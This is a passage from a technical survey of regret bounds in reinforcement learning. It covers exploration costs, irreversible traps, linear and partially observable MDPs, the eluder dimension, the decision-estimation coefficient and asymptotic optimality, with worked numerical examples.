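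The constant generalizes the Lai–Robbins formula. Write $\Delta^{*}(s,a)$ for the expected loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Then $K(M)$ is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, \Delta^{*}(s,a)$$

over exploration plans $\mu$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is the number of visits to a pair per unit of $\ln T$. A plan must be physically possible, so the agent has to enter each state as often as it leaves it. It must also provide enough evidence, in KL divergence, to reject every alternative MDP that looks the same under optimal behaviour but has different optimal policies.

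In the workshop, an agent that always repairs a worn machine cannot find out whether running it is safe. If the probability of a breakdown were below 1/90 instead of 0.5, running the machine until it broke would be the better policy. Each observation of a worn machine in use gives evidence of about 1.56 against a probability of 1/90. Each test reduces expected reward by 4 units, because half of the tests end in a breakdown. A consistently good algorithm therefore needs at least about $\ln T/1.56$ tests when $T$ is large, and its regret is at least about $2.6 \ln T$. For a million steps, that is about nine tests and a regret of about 35. The agent never stops testing completely, just as a bandit algorithm never completely stops trying inferior arms.

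Boone's theorem does not give a number of steps after which the formula becomes accurate. The constant $K(M)$ is also discontinuous, so two almost identical MDPs can have very different values of it. An agent therefore cannot calculate it directly from estimated probabilities, and Boone has to smooth the calculation first. The problem is worse in weakly communicating MDPs, where Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first having linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem.

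### The price of a recoverable mistake

A wrong choice reduces reward by at most 1 in the bandit and by at most $H$ when the task restarts after $H$ steps. Jaksch and colleagues explain that in a single run, exploration can take the agent into a bad part of the environment from which it needs up to $D$ steps to return. The diameter $D$ therefore limits the reward lost to the worst recoverable mistake, and the bias span measures that loss more precisely.

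In the workshop example, the guarantee weakens as recovery gets harder. The only setting that changes in the table is the probability that an attempt to repair a broken machine succeeds. The last column gives the time until the UCRL2 bound, at 95% confidence, falls below a loss of 1 per step.

| Repair probability | Diameter | Bias span | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 9.1 | 180 million |
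| 0.01 | 110 | 91 | 6.4 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 909 | 640 billion |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | No number is enough |

The best policy and its average reward are the same in the first three rows, because an agent that repairs the machine early never faces a breakdown. In the last row, an agent that knows the environment and starts with a good machine also loses nothing. The difference affects only an agent that still has to learn, for which a broken machine is now a trap.

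UCRL2 can run without the diameter as an input, but evaluating its guarantee requires knowing the diameter. In the workshop, the diameter depends on how hard it is to repair a broken machine, which the agent can learn only by breaking one. Even then, it may take a long time to find out whether recovery is possible. If each repair attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the agent has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, and until it succeeds it has no evidence that the machine can be repaired.

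## Environments too large to enumerate or only partly observed

The bounds for environments with several states all grow with $S$, which makes them too large to be useful for an agent that acts on images or text. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible forms, and a passage of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{400}$. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the episode length from the bound for large $K$, assuming a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Its rate of $\sqrt{SAK}$ matches the lower bound up to logarithms, so no algorithm for general MDPs can remove the dependence on $S$. With the small pictures as states and two actions, this rate falls below the largest possible regret only after $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ episodes, which would take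 80 trillion years at a billion episodes per second.

The lower bound is so high because it covers environments in which every picture behaves differently, so an agent learns nothing about one picture from its experience with another. A useful bound requires assuming some relation between states. A measure of how much there is to learn can then replace $S$ in the bound.

### Linear Markov decision processes

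Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the agent knows a feature map $\phi$, which describes each state–action pair by $d$ numbers. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards at each step $h$ are linear in these features:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle.$$

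The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The agent does not know $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$.

Suppose the agent in the workshop sees only photographs of the machine. The feature map could have $d = 6$ entries, one for each combination of condition and action. If the agent runs a half-worn machine, the map would put a weight of 1/2 on each of "good, run" and "worn, run". A good machine never breaks on the next step and a worn one breaks with probability 0.5, so the half-worn machine breaks with probability 0.25. The number of possible photographs no longer matters, but somebody has to supply a feature map that extracts the machine's condition from them.

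The value of an action is the reward plus the average value of the next state. Both are linear in $\phi$, so every policy $\pi$ has weights $w_h^\pi$ with $Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w_h^\pi \rangle$. The agent can therefore plan by estimating $d$ weights for each step, without learning the full distribution over next photographs, which could have infinitely many parameters.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, replaces the averages of UCBVI with a regression. Working backwards through the episode, it fits weights $w_h$ to the observed rewards plus the computed values of the next states, and sets

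$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ \langle \phi, w_h \rangle + \beta \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi},\; H \right\}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^\top,$$

where $\phi_\tau$ is the feature vector observed at step $h$ of an earlier episode $\tau$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The square root is the elliptical bonus, so called because the feature vectors with the same bonus form an ellipse, which is longest in the directions the agent has explored most. If every state–action pair has its own feature, $\Lambda_h$ contains the visit counts plus one and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, much as in UCBVI.

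Jin and colleagues interpret $1/(\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi)$ as the effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$. Suppose the agent has run a good machine 100 times and a worn one 3 times. The relevant entries of $\Lambda_h$ are 101 and 4, and for a half-worn machine

$$\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi = \frac{0.25}{101} + \frac{0.25}{4} \approx 0.065.$$

The agent has never seen a half-worn machine, but it is as certain about one as if it had run one about 15 times.

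### Why the bonuses stay small in total

The potential argument for the bandit relied on there being only $A$ intervals to narrow. Here the agent may never see the same feature vector twice, so the proof tracks the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ instead. Write $x_k = \phi_k^\top \Lambda_k^{-1} \phi_k$ for the squared bonus in episode $k$, without the factor $\beta$. Adding an observation multiplies the determinant by exactly $1 + x_k$. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, $x_k$ lies between 0 and 1, where $x \le 2\ln(1+x)$. Therefore

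$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k \;\le\; 2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln(1 + x_k) \;=\; 2 \ln \det \Lambda_{K+1} \;\le\; 2d \ln(1+K).$$

The last inequality holds because the determinant is a product of $d$ eigenvalues, none larger than $1+K$. A large bonus means the agent is exploring a new direction, which increases the determinant a lot, and there are only $d$ independent directions.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses at one step add up to at most $\beta\sqrt{2dK\ln(1+K)}$ over $K$ episodes. The proof needs $\beta$ to be of order $dH$. The factor $H$ is the range of the values, and the factor $d$ comes from a difficulty that also arose for UCBVI: the computed value function depends on the data. Jin and colleagues prove their error bound for all the value functions that the algorithm could compute, and this class has about $d^2$ parameters. Over the $H$ steps, regret is then of order

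$$H \cdot dH \cdot \sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K} = \sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

This rate does not depend on $S$ or $A$, but it is high for small environments. In the earlier example with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, giving each state-action pair its own feature makes $d = 100$. The rate then exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 400 million episodes, while the best tabular rate exceeds it for only the first 2,000.

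Later work brought this down to 200,000. *LSVI-UCB++*, the algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), gives more weight in the regression to observations with low estimated variance. Its regret of $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) also claims an optimal rate, but the proof in its first version failed because of how it constructed an optimistic value function. The corrected version borrows a value function that the agent rarely updates.

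Regret can also be logarithmic in the number of episodes $K$ if the best action in every state beats the others by at least $\Delta_{\min}$. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves a lower bound of order $dH^3 \ln K/\Delta_{\min}$ for every algorithm, a factor of $d$ below the upper bound for LSVI-UCB++. The lower bound applies only once $K$ reaches $(dH^3/\Delta_{\min}^2)^2$. With $d = 10$ features, $H = 20$ steps per episode and a gap of $\Delta_{\min} = 1$, that is 6.4 billion episodes.

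Regret bounds depend on which part of the environment is linear. In a linear-mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of $d$ known models. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives a bound of $\sqrt{HSAT} + dS^{3/2}\sqrt{HT}$ for these MDPs when an adversary can change the losses, so the bound still grows with the number of states $S$. If only the optimal values are linear and the transitions can be anything, regret can be exponential in $d$.

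### The eluder dimension

Linear functions are one class of hypotheses about values or rewards. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how hard it is to explore with any class $\mathcal{F}$. It counts how many times in a row two hypotheses can agree on everything the agent has observed and still disagree about the next point. A point $x_n$ counts as new if there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with

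$$\sum_{i<n} \left( f_1(x_i) - f_2(x_i) \right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad \text{but} \quad |f_1(x_n) - f_2(x_n)| > \varepsilon.$$

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is new, at some fixed tolerance of at least $\varepsilon$. If the function class $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and contains the true reward function, an optimistic agent in a bandit has regret over $T$ rounds of order $\sqrt{\text{eluder dimension} \times \ln|\mathcal{F}| \times T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

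$\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ alone is not enough to bound regret. Suppose only one of 10,000 codes opens a lock. An agent that could ask whether the code was above 5,000, and keep halving the range, would find it within 14 questions. But an agent that can only try codes rules out one at a time, so it may be wrong 9,999 times, and the eluder dimension is 9,999.

For linear functions with $d$ features, the eluder dimension is of order $d$ times a logarithm. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) quotes a formula that gives at most about 560 for 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, if the features and weights have length at most 1. The dimension is much larger for neural networks. A ReLU unit, a standard building block of these networks, outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that for a class of such units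 the dimension is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$, where $R$ sets the scale of the functions. With $R = 1$ and the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$, this lower bound is about 9.8 million. The bound is so large because a unit can be zero almost everywhere and positive only in a small region, which can take very many tries to find.

A problem with a high eluder dimension is not always hard, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several papers in which the resulting guarantee is too loose. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, found the cause in the important case of logistic models, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Regret should be low when the best action has a very low average cost, but they prove that the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the size $B$ of the model's weights, which cancels this advantage. They fix this by counting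 only hypotheses close to the truth, which reduces the dimension to about $d$ times a logarithm and moves the exponential factor into a term that does not grow with $\sqrt{T}$. Their lower bound describes how the dimension grows as $B$ increases, but its exponent is at most $B/4300$, so the exponential factor is close to 1 for any ordinary $B$.

Other recent papers apply the eluder dimension to learning from human preferences. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses a version that counts new errors in the relation between the value of one step and the next. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives an eluder-based bound with an added term for imperfect feedback.

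### The decision-estimation coefficient

A low eluder dimension is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a measure that gives lower bounds as well. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of environments the agent considers, let $\bar{M}$ be its current guess, and scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is

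$$\text{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M}, \bar{M}) = \min_{p} \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[ V^{*}(M) - V^{\pi}(M) - \gamma\, D^2\big( M(\pi), \bar{M}(\pi) \big) \right].$$

The agent chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true environment $M$. The opponent's score is the agent's regret minus a penalty for the difference between what the agent observes and what its guess $\bar{M}$ predicts. The squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ measures that difference, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always find a policy that either has low regret or produces observations that show its guess is wrong.

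For the lock, let $\bar{M}$ be an environment in which no code works. The best $p$ is uniform over the $N$ codes, which gives a coefficient of $1 - (1+2\gamma)/N$. This reaches zero at $\gamma = (N-1)/2$, which is also the average number of failures before the agent finds the right code when it tries the codes in random order.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, estimates the environment from the data so far and plays the distribution $p$ that solves this game. For a finite class, its regret over $T$ episodes is at most of the order of $\gamma \ln|\mathcal{M}|$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that $\text{dec}_\gamma \cdot T = \gamma \ln|\mathcal{M}|$. No algorithm can guarantee regret below roughly the value of $\gamma$ at which $\text{dec}_\gamma \cdot T = \gamma$, where the coefficient is now restricted to environments near $\bar{M}$. In the bandit, the coefficient is about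 $A/\gamma$, so the lower bound is the familiar $\sqrt{AT}$.

The table gives some of the lower bounds they obtain, ignoring logarithms and the episode length.

| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with $A$ arms | $\sqrt{AT}$ | The same |
| Linear MDP | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Bandit with a ReLU reward function | $2^d$ | The same |
| MDP with linear optimal values | $2^d$ | The same |
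| The same, with deterministic transitions | $d$ | The same |

With 50 features, $2^d$ is about $10^{15}$. The exponential cost of ReLU functions is therefore real and not a weakness of the eluder dimension.

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed the restriction to nearby environments by limiting $D^2$ directly. The only gap they left between the upper and lower bounds is a factor of $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ in the upper bound. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, extended the coefficient to environments whose dynamics stay fixed while the rewards change arbitrarily. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) gives the first regret bounds in these environments for agents that learn values without a model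 and see only the rewards of their own actions.

### Smooth environments

Instead of using a feature map, a designer can assume that nearby states behave alike. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, study a single run without resets in which the state is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. They assume Hölder continuity, meaning that the rewards and transition probabilities of two states $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most $L|s-s'|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the distance between the states halves this bound.

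Their algorithm, UCCRL, divides each side of the cube into $n$ parts and treats every cell as one state of a UCRL2-style algorithm. Given a limit on the bias span, regret is at most of order

$$\text{span} \times \left( n^d \sqrt{AT} + L n^{-\alpha} T \right).$$

The first term is the regret from learning about $n^d$ cells, and the second comes from ignoring differences within a cell. They balance when $n = T^{1/(2d+2\alpha)}$, which gives a rate of $T^{(2d+\alpha)/(2d+2\alpha)}$. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^d$, so in high dimensions the agent has to use coarse cells to keep the first term small. The table shows the effect for $\alpha = 1$, without constants.

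| Dimensions | Regret rate | Steps until the average loss is 0.01 | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^8$ | 100 |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^4$ |
| 3 | $T^{7/8}$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^6$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | $10^{44}$ | $10^{20}$ |

A greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 dimensions, for which the same calculation gives $10^{404}$ steps. Smoothness is therefore a practical substitute for $S$ only when the state has few dimensions. Ortner and Ryabko prove a lower bound of only $\sqrt{T}$, so better rates may exist. *A Tractable Algorithm For Finite-Horizon Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Gampa, Kondamudi and Lakshmanan, 2019) claims that any algorithm that divides the state space into cells has regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$.

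The assumption also excludes sudden changes, such as the difference between being one step from the edge of a cliff and one step past it. Ortner and Ryabko can allow such breaks if the agent knows where they are, but a safe agent would most need help with the cliffs it does not know about. Work on agents that ask a mentor for help uses a related assumption called local generalization.

### When the model class misses the truth

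All of these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the class the agent considers. Jin and colleagues also analyse a linear MDP that is slightly wrong. If the true rewards and transition probabilities differ from linear ones by at most $\zeta$ at each step, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T} + \zeta dHT,$$

again ignoring logarithms. The second term grows linearly, so the average loss need not go to zero. To get even this guarantee, the agent needs larger bonuses that depend on $\zeta$ and increase over time, so the designer has to know how wrong the model may be.

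With $\zeta = 0.01$, 6 features for the photographed workshop and 20 steps per episode, the added term is $0.01 \times 6 \times 20 = 1.2$ per step. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so the bound guarantees nothing, however long the agent learns. To limit the added loss to 0.01 per step, the model would have to be accurate to within about 0.00008.

The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound but still larger than the error. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at high speed and 0.95 at low speed, in episodes of 20 steps. High speed breaks it with probability 0.01 per step, and it can't be repaired until the episode ends. If every hypothesis in the agent's class treats high speed as safe, the agent always chooses it and earns 18.2 per episode on average. The best policy uses low speed until six steps remain and earns 19.15. The agent loses about 0.94 per episode, or 0.047 per step,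 and over a million episodes its regret is about 940,000. The loss per step is nearly five times the error of 0.01 because a broken machine earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

A larger class is more likely to contain the true environment, and universal priors go as far as covering all computable environments. But adding hypotheses increases $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ and can increase the DEC too. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) instead adapts the DEC to hypotheses that leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified.

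### Environments the agent cannot fully observe

In many tasks the agent does not see the state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that sees symptoms and laboratory results but not the disease. The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. The best policy may depend on everything the agent has seen and done. Regret compares the agent with the best policy that is also limited to such observations.

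Hidden states can make learning exponentially harder, even when there are few of them. In the earlier corridor of 20 rooms, one of five actions in each room leads forward, the others lead back to the start, and the agent earns a reward only after 20 correct actions in a row. An agent that can see which room it is in needs about 100 trials to learn the right action in every room. If every room looks the same, the agent cannot tell whether an action was correct until it has completed all 20, so each failed episode rules out only one sequence. There are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences, and the agent needs about 48 trillion episodes on average to find the right one.

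Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, identified a large class of POMDPs without this problem, which they call weakly revealing. Let $\mathbb{O}_h$ be the matrix of probabilities of each observation in each hidden state at step $h$. The condition, in the form that *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) gives, is

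$$\min_h \sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha > 0,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the $S$-th largest singular value. It guarantees that two different mixtures of hidden states never produce the same distribution of observations.

Suppose a lamp shows whether a machine is good or worn and is right with probability 0.6. The singular values of its observation matrix are 1 and 0.2, so $\alpha = 0.2$. If the lamp is right with probability 0.51, $\alpha$ is only 0.02, and the agent needs about 100 times as many readings to tell a good machine from a worn one. A lamp that is right half the time has $\alpha = 0$. A single two-colour lamp cannot satisfy the condition for three hidden states, but a multi-step version of the condition uses several observations in a row.

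Liu and colleagues prove that an optimistic agent that keeps only high-likelihood models can learn a good policy in weakly revealing POMDPs from a polynomial number of samples. The agent can then commit to that policy, which gives sublinear regret. *GEC* (2022) covers the same class with a generalized eluder dimension. For a single run without resets, *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) improves on earlier rates of $T^{2/3}$, but the agent must already know how observations depend on the hidden state. Zhou (2026), in *Across the Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Model Spectrum*, studies environments where a hidden context changes between episodes and the agent learns it only after each episode.

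### Statistical and computational hardness

A regret bound covers the agent's interactions with the environment but not the computation between them. A problem can require many interactions and little computation, or the reverse. In the dark corridor, the agent only has to go through a list of codes, but even unlimited computing power could not reduce the number of episodes it needs. In a POMDP that the agent already knows completely, it needs no interactions to learn, but finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

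| Problem | Interactions | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP (LSVI-UCB) | Polynomial in $d$ and $H$ | Polynomial |
| Smooth MDP (UCCRL) | Exponential in $d$ | No efficient method known in 2013 |
| Dark corridor | Exponential in $H$ | Trivial in each episode |
| Known POMDP | None | PSPACE-complete |

Foster and colleagues' algorithm is computationally efficient only when the agent can efficiently solve the game that defines the DEC, which is not possible for every class. Efficient computation can therefore require stronger assumptions than learning from few samples does. For example, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes only that the values of every policy are linear, which is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, but its efficient algorithm requires deterministic transitions.

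## Why no bound holds when a mistake cannot be undone

The bounds for a single run grow with the diameter, which is infinite if the agent can enter a trap. Better proofs cannot remove this limit, because if the agent can locate traps only by entering them, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one possible environment.

### Two environments and one choice

Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In the first, the agent starts in a good state and receives a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a bad state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same except that $a$ and $b$ swap roles. The agent may know exactly how both environments work, but it doesn't know which one it is in.

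Suppose the agent's first action is $a$ with probability $p$. A wrong first action loses the whole reward of $T$, so

$$\text{Regret}_1(T) \ge (1-p)\,T, \qquad \text{Regret}_2(T) \ge p\,T.$$

The regrets in the two environments add up to at least $T$, so one of them is at least $T/2$. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of $T/2$ in both environments, and no algorithm has a better worst case. In the discounted setting, the worst-case rescaled regret is at least 1/2 for every $\gamma$, so it cannot go to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

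The bandit lower bound also compared two environments, but there the agent could collect evidence while losing only a little reward on each pull. Here the agent has no evidence before its first action, so any algorithm must choose that action the same way in both environments. The agent cannot solve this by gathering more data, because the only informative observation comes from an action that may be fatal. More computing power would not help either, since the agent can already work out the best policy for each environment.

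The argument does not apply to every environment with a trap. If a third action revealed the true environment but gave no reward for that step, the agent could take it first and have a regret of 1.

Regret can grow linearly with the number of steps $T$ even when the agent always has a safe action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because an untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5, while another action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. An agent that first tries the other action after $t$ safe steps has a regret of $t/2$ if the action is good and $(T-t)/2$ if it is bad. These add up to $T/2$ for every $t$, so any rule for choosing $t$ has an expected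 regret of at least $T/4$ in one of the two cases. The agent can't learn which case it is in by waiting, because the safe action pays the same in both.

### Assumptions that exclude the problem

Resets limit the regret from a wrong choice. If Kosoy's environments restart every 20 steps, a wrong first action adds 20 to the regret, and the agent then knows which environment it is in. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a coin therefore has an expected regret of 10, however many episodes follow.

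If the diameter is finite, the agent can always get back from a bad state, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the agent leaves the bad state with probability $q$ per step, so the diameter is $1/q$. With $q = 0.001$, a wrong first action adds about 1,000 to the expected regret. With $q$ at one in a million, it adds about 632,000 over a run of a million steps. The diameter is finite in both cases, but in the second the agent is not much better off than in a permanent trap.

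Mixing assumptions require the influence of the starting state to fade over time. If that influence shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ on each step, the after-effects of a mistake shrink at the same rate. In Kosoy's environments, the starting state's influence never fades, because an agent that starts in the bad state stays there.

Even without traps, the guarantee depends on how bad the worst possible mistake is. Kosoy measures this by how fast a state's optimal value can change with the discount factor, taking the maximum over all states. This quantity is closely related to the bias span. Apart from constants, it is at most $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ under optimal behaviour, or 199 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Because the quantity is a maximum, a single remote state that takes a million steps to leave can weaken the bound for the whole environment, even if the agent never goes near that state.

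The diameter can be infinite even without a trap, if there are states the agent cannot reach. Fruit and colleagues designed TUCRL for this case. They tested it on a standard taxi simulation in which 100 of the 500 listed states cannot occur. The regret of UCRL2 grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. TUCRL's guarantee allows linear regret during an initial period of order $D^2S^3A$ steps, where $D$ is the diameter of the reachable part. For 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, that is about 1.6 million steps, ignoring logarithms.

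An agent cannot easily tell an unreachable state from one that is hard to reach. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Another gives no reward but leads with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$ to a state where the agent can get a reward of 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, every attempt to reach that state loses 1/2 in reward, so an agent with logarithmic regret can make only about $\ln T$ attempts in $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent needs about 1,000 attempts, which takes a run of about $e^{1000}$ steps at that rate. An agent therefore cannot achieve logarithmic regret here until the run is exponentially long in $1/\varepsilon$.

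TUCRL's guarantee requires that the agent can always return to its starting state, so it does not cover Kosoy's environments. Fruit and colleagues leave open the case in which the agent starts in a transient state, which it eventually leaves for good. In a weakly communicating MDP, starting there does not limit the agent's long-run reward, because every policy ends up in the same connected part. In a general MDP, different exits can lead to parts with different rewards, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

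### Regret on the agent's own states

Some theorems appear to contradict this impossibility. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, prove a regret rate of $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$ for a single run, with no resets and no limit on the diameter. The result is possible because they define regret as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T, \qquad \ell_t = V^{*}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t),$$

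where $s_t$ is the state the agent is in at step $t$ and $V$ is the discounted value, without rescaling. The benchmark starts afresh from wherever the agent has ended up. Liu and Su, in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2020), use the same comparison up to a factor of $1-\gamma$.

In Kosoy's first environment with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that chooses $b$ first adds 100 to its regret at that step, because the best possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and the agent's value is 0. From then on, the agent is in the bad state, where both values are 0, so its total regret stays at 100 however long the run lasts.

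Some episodic definitions without a reset have the same effect. Kosoy describes one that compares the agent, in each episode, with a policy that copies the agent's choices in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. With episodes of 20 steps, the wrong first action adds 20 to the regret in the first episode and nothing in later episodes, because the comparison policy then starts in the trap too.

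| Measure | Result after a wrong first action, over a million steps |
|---|---|
| Regret against the best policy from the start | 1,000,000 |
| Regret on the agent's own states, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 |
| Regret by episode without a reset, 20 steps each | 20 |
| Asymptotic optimality | The agent counts as optimal from the second step |

He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in the first few steps and remain stuck there, so neither their regret bound nor the related sample complexity guarantees ensure that it learns a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs. A bound on this kind of regret limits how badly the agent acts from its current state, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoided a disaster.

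### Asymptotic optimality

The last row of the table refers to a standard that researchers use for environments much more general than MDPs, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

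where $h_t$ is the history so far and $V$ is the rescaled discounted value of the future. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this difference goes to zero, so the agent may make infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

$V^{*}$ takes the agent's own history as given, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal under both versions. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and consider it an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some errors are final.

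Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. No policy without randomness is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments, given a computable discount function. The proof relies on the agent eventually having to stop exploring for long stretches, after which the environment can change without the agent noticing. An agent that explores at random times can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its planning horizon is bounded.

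### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment is dangerous for an agent. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every definable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

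The main step is a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation recurs forever, and the agent carries out some plan in it only five times. Suppose also that a second computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never collects the higher reward. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any finite number of times, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often.

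If the agent keeps getting opportunities to run a plan that destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound is 0.7% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 500 attempts, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows. The only alternative is that such opportunities stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act, but they accept that the term does not suit a chess program.

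Kosoy's environments violate the no-heaven assumption, because the good state gives a reward of 1 forever. If it gives 0.9 instead, the theorem applies and the outlook is worse. An agent that considered only the two environments could make a lucky first choice and then stay in the good state. An agent that must be optimal in all computable environments cannot stay there, because in some of them the other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. So it eventually takes that action and enters the trap, after which it counts as optimal.

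For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker: every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling), Inq and BayesExp try everything even when a heaven exists. It was already known that agents with sublinear regret in trap-free MDPs fall into traps elsewhere. The theorem covers more agents, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker condition than sublinear regret.

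Cohen and colleagues describe the result as covering any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". This is too broad, because an agent can give every environment some probability and still stop exploring, and then it is not asymptotically optimal. The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it sets no time by which the agent must have tried a dangerous plan. An agent that satisfies the theorem's conditions could still survive for a very long time.

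### How the prior decides whether the agent explores

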